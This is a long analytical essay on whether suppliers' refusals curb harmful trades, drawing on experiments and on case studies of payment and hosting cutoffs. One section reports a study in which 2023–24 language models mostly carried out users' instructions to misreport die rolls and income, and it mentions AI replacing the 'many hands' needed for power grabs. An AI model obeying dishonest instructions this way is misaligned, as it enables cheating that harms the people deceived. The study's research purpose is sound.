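A person is *pivotal* when the outcome depends on their choice. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested whether people do more harm when they are less likely to be pivotal. Their 252 participants, mostly students, could take €10 and have a mouse gassed, or take nothing and save it. A video showed them how the mice would die. In one condition, 124 participants each decided the fate of one mouse. The other 128 were in groups of eight, with eight mice per group, and chose simultaneously. If one or more members took the money, all eight mice died.

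Among participants who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups (p = 0.04). Every mouse in every group died. The mice were laboratory surplus and would all have died without the experiment, but participants learned this only afterwards.

A short calculation shows why being in a group might matter. Let the value of €10 be 1, let c be the moral cost a participant attaches to the death of the mice, and let p be the probability that the other seven all refuse. Taking the money yields 1 − c, because the mice certainly die. Refusing yields −(1 − p)c, because they still die unless everyone else refuses too. Taking the money is at least as good whenever

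c ≤ 1/p.

Someone who decides alone is certain to be pivotal (p = 1) and refuses if they mind causing the harm more than they value €10. Someone who sees a one-in-four chance of being pivotal refuses only if they mind it more than four times as much as they value the money. Each person who gives in also lowers p for the rest, so groups that understand the situation well should behave worse than groups that don't.

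Participants' beliefs fit this account. The more likely participants thought they were to be pivotal, the less often they took the money (a rank correlation of −0.54). But among those who put their chance of being pivotal at zero, 17.9% still refused the €10, even though they believed that refusing would save nothing.

One willing group member was enough for the mice to be killed, just as one willing supplier is enough at a stage of a supply chain. Under this rule, nearly all the mice would have died even without the excuse. If group members had refused as often as people who decided alone (54% of the time), all eight would have refused in about 0.7% of groups. At the actual refusal rate of 41.4%, the figure is below 0.1%. The excuse matters more where there are few suppliers. With three suppliers, the same fall in the refusal rate would cut the chance that all of them refuse from about 16%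 to 7%.

Falk and colleagues then ran a similar test with 481 new participants, who could keep €10 or have €15 donated to a charity for children with cancer. Among those who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed a joint donation of €120. Before an unexpected second round, group members learned whether someone had destroyed their donation. The share who kept the money then rose by 12.5 points in groups but barely changed among people who decided alone.

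In a third version, 30 groups of eight made their choices one after another, and each member saw what the earlier ones had done. This version is probably closest to the position of a bank or host, which can often find out whether competitors already serve a customer. Only two groups saved their donation. About 32% of participants took the money while the donation was intact, and about 95% did after someone had destroyed it.

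In the opening round, 43.3% of the people who had to choose first took the money, about the same share as among people who decided alone. Of the 17 who refused, 15 then saw a later member destroy the donation anyway. In the next round, 76.7% of first movers took the money. A company that turns away a customer and then watches a competitor sign the contract may also become less willing to refuse.

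Students choosing anonymously for €10 are an imperfect model of compliance staff. A bank employee gains little personally from one more merchant account and may lose her job over a bad one, which should make refusal easier. But her colleagues may also urge her to meet a sales target, a pressure the students did not face.

### Can a social norm protect refusal?

People who believe an action is plainly wrong might not be swayed by the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. Bartling and Özdemir tested this in a series of experiments, published as *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023). The 2017 working paper of the same title reported that participants did not use the excuse when a social norm marked the selfish action as immoral, but that the excuse made them more selfish when no such norm existed. The published version states only that the data are consistent with the possibility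 that a clear norm limits the excuse's effect.

*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) reached a much less comforting result. Participants traded in an experimental market where each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. Most knew that such behavior was wrong. When the researchers asked about a simpler choice, 841 of 1,022 participants rated keeping €1 instead of donating €1.50 as socially inappropriate.

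The researchers varied how much each person could trade. The limit was one unit per round in one market and three in another, and a trader who held back in either could reduce the total harm. In a third market each trader could serve all the demand alone, so one person's restraint did not reduce it. Some trades earned almost nothing and did comparatively large harm. In the one-unit market 16% of participants attempted such trades, compared with 32% in the three-unit market and 83% in the third.

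Participants in all three markets considered trading about equally inappropriate, so they had stopped acting on their judgment rather than come to see trading as acceptable. The result also appeared in groups made up only of people with roughly average moral preferences, so it could not have been due to a few unscrupulous traders. When the researchers led some traders to believe that more of the others were active, those traders became more active too.

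Repetition alone is less likely to explain the selfish behavior in these experiments than in an earlier one with mice. Falk and Szech found in that 2013 experiment that markets erode morals, but Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir repeated it and concluded that repeated play caused the decline. Ziegler and colleagues had a comparison group make individual decisions as many times as the traders traded, and in the charity experiment repetition made people more selfish only in groups.

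Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, addressed the disagreement with a survey of 2,414 Germans. Participants chose between cheaper products with higher carbon emissions and more expensive ones with lower emissions, such as a flight or a train from Munich to Paris. The researchers carried out one choice for a random fifth of participants, who received either the money saved or a matching donation to a climate charity. Some participants read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. In preliminary results, reading this led participants to make more selfish choices, especially about travel and clothing. It also made selfish behaviour seem more common and more acceptable, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had found the norm equally strong in every market.

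Another version of the survey told participants that if they didn't fly, the seat might stay empty. This "waste excuse" had an even stronger effect. A cloud company with idle servers may be similarly tempted to accept a harmful project, even if no rival would take it.

The results probably conflict because a norm helps people refuse only while they still lose something by breaking it, even if only their self-respect. If so, voluntary codes of conduct will do little in a crowded market unless someone enforces them, as the card networks enforced their rules with fines.

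### When a machine receives the instruction

A dishonest instruction fails if the person who receives it refuses to carry it out. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues investigated what happens when a machine receives it instead, in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, a person reports the result of a die roll and earns more for a higher number, which gives them a reason to lie.

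Delegation made the people giving the instructions less honest. When participants reported die rolls themselves, about 95% told the truth. When they could have a machine report the rolls by setting it a general goal, anywhere from accuracy to maximum profit, fewer than a fifth stayed honest. Setting a goal let them profit from a lie without telling it or asking for it.

In other studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and large language models to carry out. Both generally followed honest instructions. When the instructions called for outright cheating, fewer than half of the human agents complied, even though refusing could cost them money, while the language models complied in most cases. The same contrast appeared in a task about reporting income for tax.

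They also tested guardrails, which were short instructions to discourage cheating. General reminders to behave ethically had little effect. Explicitly forbidding misreporting in that task worked best, especially when the instruction appeared alongside the user's request, but it usually reduced cheating without ending it. Someone also has to foresee the misuse to write such a specific instruction. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to current systems. Lying about a die roll is also a minor offence, and developers train models much harder to refuse to help with serious crimes.

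The comparison still matters for refusal because organisations are giving AI models work that employees might have declined to do. Suppose a project needs ten clerks, and each independently has an 80% chance of complying. The chance that all ten comply is about 11%, and a manager who meets resistance has to find replacements. If copies of one model do all ten jobs, they will tend to make the same choice, so the chance that every job gets done could be close to 80%. Anthropic, which develops Claude, is similarly concerned that AI could replace the "many hands" that seizures of power have traditionally needed.

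The same uniformity can also favour refusal. A model that reliably declines a task declines it in every office that uses it, so a manager cannot get around the refusal by asking another copy, as they might with human clerks. The developer then largely decides whether the task is refused, and an operator who disagrees would have to find another model, perhaps an open-weight one.

### What companies did when asked

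Field tests better reflect how real intermediaries behave. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman studied firms that set up companies for clients. A shell company has no real business but can hold property and bank accounts, so it is useful for hiding money. International standards therefore require firms that set up such companies to establish who their clients are.

The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company with as much confidentiality as possible. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 providers in 182 countries. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. If each reply had an independent 22% chance of asking for no documents, a customer with ten replies would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one such provider. The true odds varied by country, and providers in tax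 havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

The researchers randomly varied what the emails said. Some suggested a risk of corruption, because the sender worked on government contracts in a country known for bribery. Others hinted at terrorist finance. The hints of terrorist finance made providers clearly less willing to deal with the sender, though some still offered a company without checking who was asking. Signs of corruption made less difference. Mentioning the international rules did not make providers more likely to follow them. Offering to pay extra for secrecy made them less likely to ask for documents, which is direct evidence that some intermediaries will make exceptions to their own rules for money.

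These percentages only approximate refusal rates. A provider who asks for a certified passport copy is still willing to sell, but on terms that would put off a criminal, while one who never answers may have recognised the danger or just overlooked the email. Findley, Nielson and Sharman later approached banks for company accounts, using customers whose apparent risk varied widely, and again found that the risk made little difference to the responses. However, some of the banks that sent friendly replies might still have refused to open an account once they saw the paperwork.

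Researchers have also tested companies that make DNA to order, many of which screen what their customers request. Edison, Toner and Esvelt, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in 2024 that 36 of the 38 providers they tested shipped an order that screening should have stopped. Because this result measures the screening system as a whole, it cannot separate companies that would knowingly have served a dangerous customer from those that failed to recognise one. Better detection would help companies that want to refuse, but those that prefer not to check would need a different remedy.

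Even a perfect count of refusals would not show whether they deterred anyone. The customer in these tests was a researcher, who recorded each refusal and moved to the next name on the list. A real money launderer might have given up after three rejections, paid a premium to the fourth provider or used a relative's company. The laboratory tests don't show this either, because their rules fixed in advance what refusing could achieve, with the mice saved only if at least eight people refused. To learn what operators do when a supplier turns them away, researchers have to follow real operators that have lost one.

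## Websites that lost their payment processors or hosts

Websites suit this kind of research because outsiders can place test orders, count a forum's posts or buy traffic estimates before and after a supplier leaves. Researchers have studied spam-advertised shops, online cigarette sellers and a harassment forum this way. The evidence on sexual deepfake sites is newer and has more gaps.

### Spam shops and their merchant accounts

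The 2011 spam study found that three banks handled over 95% of the trade. Hardly anyone had made a concerted attempt to close the shops' accounts, but within months several organisations were trying. In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk and raised its fines for banks that broke the rules. Brand owners and payment companies had also agreed, with the White House's help, on a faster way to handle complaints backed by test purchases.

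McCoy and colleagues treated these complaints as a natural experiment. Over two years they tried to place 676 orders with 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 sellers of counterfeit software, and 429 went through. Card issuers gave them the payment records, so they knew which bank account received each payment. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints, the earliest from November 2011. In all but a handful of cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

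The researchers then checked what happened to the programme's next order. They compared accounts that someone had complained about with accounts that had fallen out of use without a complaint.

| Next order from the same programme | Pharmacies, no complaint (141) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
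| Paid through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

*What followed the loss of a merchant account, with the number of accounts in brackets.*

After complaints, the pharmacies mostly lost their bank but could still sell. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop after a complaint, but that result is based on six accounts out of 16. The accounts without complaints are also an imperfect comparison, because some of them probably closed under pressure too, after a bank became nervous or too many customers disputed charges.

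Changing banks was expensive. Banks that accept high-risk merchants commonly withhold 10% of their revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines, and a merchant accused of a crime can lose all the withheld money. If a programme sells $1 million of pills a month and its bank withholds 10% for 180 days, the bank holds about $600,000 at any time. McCoy and colleagues reported that in many cases the amount withheld exceeded $1 million. High-risk merchants might also pay 10% or more of each sale in processing fees, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop.

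PharmCash, a modest-sized pharmacy programme, survived several such losses. It had accounts at one bank in Mauritius and another in Georgia when complaints arrived in mid-November 2011. Both accounts were gone within two months, but PharmCash soon had a new one at each bank. Another round of complaints apparently closed those too, so it moved to two Chinese banks and kept selling. 33Drugs prepared in advance by spreading its payments over four banks, which cost more but meant that no single bank could stop it. Mailien, the programme behind Pharmacy Express, used one account at a time, and the researchers' orders failed whenever it was switching.

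The campaign against counterfeit software went further, with one large manufacturer complaining about every programme and then pursuing each new account the programmes obtained. They had relied on four banks, but from late November 2011 three of those dropped out and the programmes tried eleven others. OEMPay told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it would close while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum soon announced that all the software programmes had closed.

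That was an exaggeration. Two programmes escaped by removing the manufacturer's products from their shops. They kept selling pirated copies of other companies' software, because only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of that brand. Part of the disruption was also coincidental, because one of the four original banks, Latvijas Krajbanka, was caught up in a Baltic banking crisis that month.

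Even so, the manufacturer had found a way to deter even the last bank willing to serve these operators. A high premium is worth little to a bank that expects a complaint, and perhaps a fine, soon after it opens the account. McCoy and colleagues concluded that closing accounts "here and there" raises operators' costs, but that only sustained pursuit makes the operators shut down.

Nobody had pursued the pharmacies as thoroughly, and they had more money to resist with. Their main defence was screening out undercover buyers, which also drove away real ones. Fourteen programmes telephoned customers to confirm orders. Others asked for scans of driving licences or credit cards, and a spammer working for one of them complained that only about 10% of his orders now went through. Some programmes served only existing customers, although an earlier study had found that repeat orders made up only about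 30% of sales. Several replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent, sildenafil citrate, so that no brand owner could complain, but they risked American customers not recognising the name.

Pharmacies also lied to the card networks about what they sold. In 2010, close to 90% of the pharmacies' transactions carried the correct code for pharmaceuticals. By mid-2012, nearly 70% carried a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller ran its payments through the account of a car-rental agency in Spain. Such arrangements are fragile because a bank that discovers one can close it without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

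Other payment methods did little to help. Some pharmacies tried Western Union and electronic cheques, while software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin, reportedly without success. In March 2012 one spammer wrote that Visa was "burning us with napalm". The data end that summer, so they don't show whether the pharmacies recovered later. Some orders may also have failed because a shop recognised the researchers, in which case its real customers could still pay.

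### Cigarette sellers without cards or couriers

In the early 2000s hundreds of websites sold cheap cigarettes to Americans, usually advertising them as tax-free and seldom checking buyers' ages properly. State governments had little success against the sellers, who often traded from tribal land or abroad, so they approached the companies that handled the sellers' payments and deliveries. On 17 March 2005 the major card companies and PayPal agreed with federal and state authorities to stop processing payments for these sales. That October the main private couriers agreed to stop delivering cigarettes to consumers. No law required either refusal, although the firms were negotiating with attorneys general who could have sued them.

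Ribisl, Williams and colleagues (2011) had been tracking these websites since before the agreements. *Effectiveness of State and Federal Government Agreements* covers 664 sellers in January 2005 and 762 a year later.

| Advertised by the seller | January 2005 | January 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Cards or PayPal | 99.2% | 37.4% |
| Cheques or money orders | 36.4% | 78.3% |
| UPS, FedEx or DHL | 32.2% | 5.6% |
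| US Postal Service | 83.5% | 92.7% |

*Payment and delivery methods before and after the two agreements.*

Nearly every seller took cards before the agreements and only about a third took cheques, so most had to arrange a new way to be paid. Losing the couriers mattered less because most sellers already used the Postal Service, which the second agreement did not cover.

Traffic followed the same pattern. Ribisl and colleagues bought estimates of visitor numbers for the 50 sites that had been most popular in January 2005. Traffic had shown no trend in the year before the card companies acted. Between the two agreements, average traffic, adjusted for the growth of the internet, fell by 16% a month, from a peak of about 36,000 visitors per site to about 11,000. After the couriers withdrew, it fell by 2.5% a month, to about 8,000. Traffic dropped at nearly all the sites, including those that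 stayed open, and had not recovered by January 2007, 22 months after the first agreement.

The figures on closures are less impressive. Of the sellers on the January 2005 list, 57.9% had gone a year later, up from 45.0% the year before. But that share had already risen from 31.1% to 45.0% before any provider refused them service, so the agreements may merely have coincided with an existing trend. New sellers also arrived so quickly that the total grew by nearly 100 before it fell to 497 in 2007.

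The traffic data don't include these newcomers. About 280 of the January 2005 sellers survived the following year, so about 480 of the 762 were new to the list. By October 2005 the 50 leading sites had together lost about 1.25 million visitors a month. The newcomers would have replaced the whole loss if each had attracted just 2,600 visitors a month. They probably attracted fewer, since an unknown site that takes only cheques would struggle to draw that many people, but some of the lost traffic may well have gone to them. However, sales at the old sites could have fallen further than traffic did, because some visitors may have given up at the checkout when they learned that they had to post a cheque.

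Online sales continued, as *Price, convenience, the buying experience, and other motivations* recounts, and Congress responded with the PACT Act, which became law in 2010. It barred most cigarettes from the post and required sellers to check ages and pay taxes. In early 2014, researchers had ten teenagers try to buy cigarettes from 68 popular websites with cards and electronic cheques. About a third of the attempts succeeded, and the Postal Service delivered all of those orders. The other attempts all failed because of payment problems rather than age checks. Nine years after the card companies' agreement, payment was still the strongest barrier, though an incomplete one.

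The refusals also covered only the product they named. By 2014 more than 3,000 websites sold e-cigarettes, over three times as many as a year earlier. According to UNC Lineberger's *Williams published in Tobacco Control*, they took payment and delivered orders much as cigarette sellers had before the restrictions. Congress extended the PACT Act to e-cigarettes in 2021. The digital-rights group EFF instead objects that payment companies have used a "voluntary" 2005 agreement to ban lawful sales without any law or court judgment.

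### Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members harass people, many of them transgender, disabled or autistic, and publish their private details. Some of its targets have killed themselves. On 5 August 2022 a member falsely told police in London, Ontario, that a Canadian trans activist had committed murders and was planning more, to get armed officers sent to her home. On 22 August she began a Twitter campaign to make the forum's service providers, above all Cloudflare, drop it.

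Cloudflare protected Kiwi Farms from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. An attacker can rent the tools for as little as $10, so a widely hated site needs protection to stay online. Cloudflare's refusal to keep protecting Kiwi Farms was therefore powerful partly because other people were illegally attacking the site. A peaceful but unpopular site that nobody was attacking would have lost much less.

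*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) draws on an unusually complete record of what happened to Kiwi Farms, combining more than ten million forum posts going back to 2013 with messages from its Telegram channels and estimates of its web traffic. Cloudflare at first declined to act, arguing that dropping a customer over its content would set a bad precedent and would only slow the forum down. It changed its mind on 3 September, citing an "immediate threat to human life". Kiwi Farms moved to DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor, which dropped it two days later. DiamWall, a third protection company, dropped it on 15 September.

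The forum then went offline from 19 to 26 September, even on the dark web, which people reach through anonymity software. It returned for about a month until Zayo blocked it. Zayo is one of only about 15 "Tier-1" companies, which carry traffic across the internet's backbone. After another week offline, the forum was back and fairly stable by 30 October, eight weeks after Cloudflare's refusal.

The site recovered largely by providing for itself the services that companies had refused it. Its operators used free software to build a defence against attacks, moved the site to a hosting company that the site's owner had founded, and found other networks to carry its traffic. A competent administrator could do all of this, so the refusals could set him back only a little.

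At the end of 2022, Kiwi Farms' posts, active users and traffic were still down by about half. Earlier refusals had no visible effect on the forum's overall activity, even though Visa, Mastercard and PayPal banned it in 2016 and hundreds of companies refused to rent it servers between 2014 and 2019. The members who stayed after 2022 wrote nearly as often as before, so the decline came mainly from people leaving.

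Vu and colleagues found that about half of the forum's 5,159 core members, who had written some 80% of its posts, remained active after the disruption, compared with 13% of other members. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the refusals, because they seem to count everyone who had posted over nearly ten years, including people who had lost interest long before the disruption. The halving of daily activity is not inflated by these earlier departures.

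While the forum was down, many members talked on its Telegram channels instead. On some days, the forum and Telegram together carried more messages than the forum had before the campaign. Most of this activity returned to the forum when it reopened, and the researchers saw no significant move to its main rival, Lolcow Farm. Publicity also brought in new people. Searches for Kiwi Farms rose sevenfold when Cloudflare stopped serving the site, and almost 1,500 newcomers posted over the following months. For about two weeks, their posts scored more than twice as high as usual on an automated measure of toxicity.

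The campaign against Kiwi Farms produced nearly 900 tweets on 25 August but almost none a few weeks later, after the activist had declared the forum dead. The forum's operators kept working on repairs until the end of the year. Vu and colleagues concluded that refusals by suppliers, and court orders against them, are unlikely to defeat a dispersed community unless someone can also arrest or deter the people who maintain its site.

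Harica, a Greek organisation, is one of only two bodies that issue security certificates for dark-web addresses. In May 2023 it announced that it would revoke the forum's certificates and gave the operators three days to find another issuer. Harica's staff received threats, but also a polite message that pointed out how few alternatives existed, and the next day it postponed the decision. In the laboratory experiments, people refused more often when they believed their choice would decide the outcome, but the same belief made Harica hesitate to refuse.

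The forum suffered more attacks in 2023, returned to its earlier level of activity at some point, and then moved mainly to the dark web between May and July. The halving may therefore have lasted only months. Vu and colleagues also had no data on offline harassment, so their study doesn't show whether the forum did less damage to its targets when it had half as many posts.

### The closure of MrDeepFakes

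MrDeepFakes looks like the clearest case of a supplier's refusal working. In November 2023 the site hosted 43,000 deepfake videos of about 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views, according to research quoted by NHPR. By 5 May 2025 it had closed, blaming the loss of data and of an unnamed service provider.

If the provider stored the only copy of the site's files, the site could have lost its data when the provider left. But the operator could easily have kept another copy, since 43,000 videos at 200 megabytes each would fit on one large hard drive. Kiwi Farms lost a series of suppliers but reopened within weeks because its operators still had their data and wanted to carry on. MrDeepFakes immediately announced that it would never relaunch, which suggests that its operator no longer wanted to run it.

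The operator of Mr. Deepfakes had other reasons to stop. According to 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*, Der Spiegel said in January 2025 that it had identified the person behind the site as a 36-year-old hospital worker in Toronto. In the week before the shutdown notice, the US House of Representatives voted for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which included penalties for publishing intimate images without consent. CBC News and Bellingcat published articles about the alleged operator two days after the first reports of the closure, according to the dates in the OECD's *Notorious AI-Powered Deepfake Porn Site Shuts Down*. Reporters usually contact people before naming them, so he may well have known the articles were coming.

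These pressures could have worked together. Operators who fear exposure and prosecution have less reason to keep a site running, so a smaller added obstacle is enough to make them close it. Two years earlier, the same refusal might have caused only a week of downtime while the site moved to a new host. The provider may also have refused partly because of the bill or the press coverage.

Whether the closure of MrDeepFakes reduced the harm depends on where its audience went, and news reports from that week came too early to show this. Traffic to the leading nudify sites barely rose over the following months, so users do not seem to have moved there in large numbers. But those sites sell fake nudes of anyone in a customer's photograph, while MrDeepFakes mostly showed videos of celebrities, so its regular visitors would more likely have looked for another video site.

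### Nudify sites and Civitai

Many mainstream firms have yet to refuse service to nudify sites, so they could still test what refusal does to the trade. In October 2025 ten of the top sites received more than 10 million visits. Indicator found that five of them used Cloudflare and six let customers log in with a Google account. Meta had run at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudify tools since 10 September, and X was selling one tool a blue badge. The new American law had no immediate effect on this dependence. In the two weeks after it passed, ten nudify services were still present on platforms such as Apple, Google, Meta, Telegram and X, according to Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video*.

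Some firms announced refusals but did not enforce them. Meta had committed to keeping promotions for nudify apps off its platforms, yet ISD found over 600 identical advertisements for such tools that British users of Facebook and Instagram could have seen between April and July 2025. If a company does not enforce its refusal, continued sales don't show how well operators can cope without that company.

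Sites can evidently survive without Cloudflare, Amazon or a Google login. Half of Indicator's ten leading sites did not use Cloudflare, and four did not use a Google login. Over a quarter of the larger sample that Lakatos and Mantzarlis examined showed no sign of using either Amazon or Cloudflare. Losing these services would probably make a site slower, less convenient or easier to attack, so refusing service is more likely to shrink these sites than to close them.

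Firms that want to refuse service also have to work out who they are dealing with. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) traced the companies behind Clothoff and several similar services, and found links between brands that had appeared to belong to different companies. Older copies of the pages listed the owner of the Undress and Nudify sites as the owner of three Clothoff sites too, and three of four payment pages used the same image and title. A processor that closes one company's account may therefore keep serving the same people under another name. ISD likewise found that a fairly small number of connected groups run many of the sites. If processors shared what they knew about these groups, one investigation could lead them to close the accounts of several brands.

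Customers can avoid paying by card on the site itself. Most of the Telegram bots that make fake nudes accept Telegram Stars, a currency that users buy through Apple's or Google's app store. The card company presumably sees an ordinary app purchase and so doesn't apply its rules against nudify services. But these payments depend on Telegram, and Telegram can see which bots receive the Stars.

The model-sharing site Civitai had much more to lose from a reputation for abuse than an anonymous nudify service does. Its card processor dropped it in May 2025, within weeks of the site's ban on models of real people and amid other changes to its rules on sexual content. Civitai stayed open and looked for other ways to take payment. The timing makes it hard to separate the processor's influence on these changes from that of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law that month. But when a site tightens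 its rules to keep a provider, it gives up part of its project without losing the provider, and a study that counts only closed accounts would miss this effect.

### Why payments mattered more in some cases

Online pharmacies, software pirates and cigarette sellers relied on small purchases by strangers, who pay by card. One large pharmacy received over 95% of its revenue through the card networks. The forum Kiwi Farms could lose Visa, Mastercard and PayPal without losing its audience, because its members came to post. It needed money only for its running costs, which a few supporters or its owner could presumably cover. A site that depends on donations, as WikiLeaks did when card companies cut it off in 2010, falls between these cases.

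Customers' patience also mattered. A smoker who saves money on every carton has a reason to write a cheque and wait for the post. Someone who wants a cheap copy of a program tonight can find another seller or download it free, which may be why Bitcoin and PayPal did not save the software shops. Nudify customers face little inconvenience because they can pay with Telegram Stars in an app already on their phones.

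Banks were easier to influence as a group than hosting companies, because Visa can fine any bank that accepts its cards or ultimately stop it from serving merchants. No organisation has the same power over hosting companies. Cloudflare, DDoS-Guard and DiamWall each decided separately whether to serve Kiwi Farms, and the forum had time to look for a replacement after each refusal. The Tier-1 networks were the closest thing to a common bottleneck, but they blocked the forum only intermittently, and its operators routed traffic around them.

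Banks were also slower and more expensive to replace. Kiwi Farms could build its own protection and hosting, but a pharmacy that lost its bank had to find another bank.

Hosting can still matter more than payment when the host holds something the operator cannot replace. MrDeepFakes, for example, may have had no copy of its files except the one its provider held. A host can also do lasting damage by taking a site offline for a few weeks if users leave during that time, as many casual members of Kiwi Farms apparently did.

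The campaigns also differed in how long they could last. The software manufacturer had money at stake and each test purchase cost only a few tens of dollars, so it could keep complaining for as long as the shops kept opening accounts. The volunteers against Kiwi Farms had only public attention, which ran out in weeks. The manufacturer's method should work against nudify sites that take cards, since an investigator could buy credits as easily as software. But no single victim has a claim against every nudify site the way the manufacturer had one against every shop that sold its software, so someone with a broader mandate, such as a regulator or a well-funded charity, would have to keep making the test purchases.

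## Measured supply cuts in goods and finance

Researchers who study websites can count visitors and failed orders, but they seldom learn how much a refusal cost the operator. Trade and lending leave better records, including prices, customs entries and loan contracts. Economists have used these records to study what happened when drug makers, a government at war and the coal industry each lost a large part of their supply of goods or finance.

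### How a sudden cut isolates its own effect

Suppose the price of a drug doubles over a year. Suppliers may have left the market, or more people may have started using the drug. A researcher who sees only the price cannot tell which one happened.

A sudden loss of suppliers makes this easier, because demand usually changes slowly. If two large suppliers close in May and the price jumps soon afterwards, a gradual change in taste is an unlikely explanation. The suppliers must also have left for reasons unrelated to demand. If they closed because their customers were already disappearing, sales would have fallen anyway. Similarly, closures among online cigarette sellers were hard to interpret because they were already becoming more common before the card companies acted.

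Researchers also look for a comparison group that the cut didn't affect. If the price of a machine part rises by 50% for a buyer under sanctions and by 10% for everyone else, they attribute the extra 40 percentage points to the sanctions. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. It works only if the two prices would otherwise have moved together. If the cut affected everyone to some degree, researchers can compare those who lost most of their suppliers with those who lost few.

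### Methamphetamine ingredients, 1995

In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two companies that appear to have supplied more than half of the ingredients methamphetamine makers were using. A new law let the agency revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent.

Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured the consequences. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%.

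The price returned to its original level within four months, but purity, admissions and arrests took up to eighteen months to approach theirs. The price alone therefore understates the disruption. If hospital admissions halved at once and then climbed back steadily over eighteen months, the closures prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. The true figure may be higher, because use had been rising before May 1995 and would probably have kept rising.

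Felony arrests for methamphetamine also halved, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. Pollack called this odd in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*. One possible explanation is that people who kept buying the drug at three times the price committed more crime to pay for it, offsetting any fall in crime among those who stopped.

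Even with these limits, the closures were "quite possibly the DEA's greatest success" against the supply of a major illegal drug, according to research quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*. The same passage attributes the success to a highly concentrated market for ingredients and says it may be hard to repeat with cocaine or heroin, whose sources are more scattered.

Later controls on methamphetamine support the warning. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied a state law that made one ingredient available only on prescription and found no evidence that the law affected the price of methamphetamine. They concluded that such laws can close small local laboratories, but production may move out of state.

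Much methamphetamine production eventually moved out of the United States. Mexico became the main supplier of the American market, and between 2007 and 2015 the price per pure gram fell from $152 to $66 while purity rose from 56% to 92%, according to DEA figures in *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*. Midgette and Reuter (2024) suggest that the controls disrupted the market briefly but may have encouraged producers to innovate. They link rising deaths from the drug to its greater potency, wider availability and lower prices, all of which followed the shift to large operations in Mexico. If the controls hastened that shift, the displacement made the harm worse in the long run.

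The DEA forced the two companies to close, but the makers would also have had to find other sources if both companies had chosen to stop supplying them. The four months and the eighteen months are therefore useful guides to what a voluntary refusal of the same size might achieve in that market.

A voluntary refusal of the same size is much less likely, however. Companies that supply over half of an illegal trade presumably have the fewest scruples or care least who their customers are. The suppliers most willing to refuse probably account for little of the trade, so their departure would barely change the price. The DEA could also threaten any company that replaced the two, which a firm that merely refuses cannot do, and the market still recovered.

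### Chinese goods for Russia's arms industry

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies restricted exports of goods that Russia's arms industry could use. China did not join them, so Russia lost many of its suppliers but kept a very large one. This makes Russia a good case for measuring what a willing supplier charges when others have stopped selling.

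Russia no longer publishes detailed trade statistics, so Korhonen and Simola (2024), two economists at the Bank of Finland, used the export records of its main trading partners and applied the difference-in-differences method to technology goods. In November 2025 they published new results showing that the median price Russia paid for sanctioned Chinese products rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024 (Ma, 2025, *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*). Prices of similar goods sent to other countries rose by only 9% (The Moscow Times, 2025, *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia*).

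Other comparisons from the same research give smaller figures. RBC-Ukraine reported that the median price of controlled imports rose 75% while prices of other goods stayed stable. Ma also reported that sanctioned products cost 40% more overall than non-sanctioned ones. Even 40% is a large mark-up, but some of it may reflect better goods, because the price in such data is usually the value of a shipment divided by its quantity. If a Russian factory replaced German bearings with the best Chinese ones, the average price would rise even if no seller charged it a premium.

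The mark-up reduced China's supply to Russia of ball bearings, which arms makers and ordinary factories both need. Between 2021 and 2024, the value of these exports rose by 76% but the quantity fell by 13%, so Russia was paying about twice as much per unit. The unit price of tapered roller bearings nearly quadrupled.

Chinese sellers could charge this much because Russian buyers had few alternatives, as the theory of the willing supplier's premium predicts. China supplies half of Russia's imported goods, while Russia buys only 3% of China's goods exports, according to Capital Economics figures quoted by Ma. A source close to the Russian government complained to Reuters that China's behaviour was sometimes "outright robbery", The Moscow Times reported. Turkish sellers also charged Russian importers 25 to 55% more for sanctioned goods than they charged customers elsewhere.

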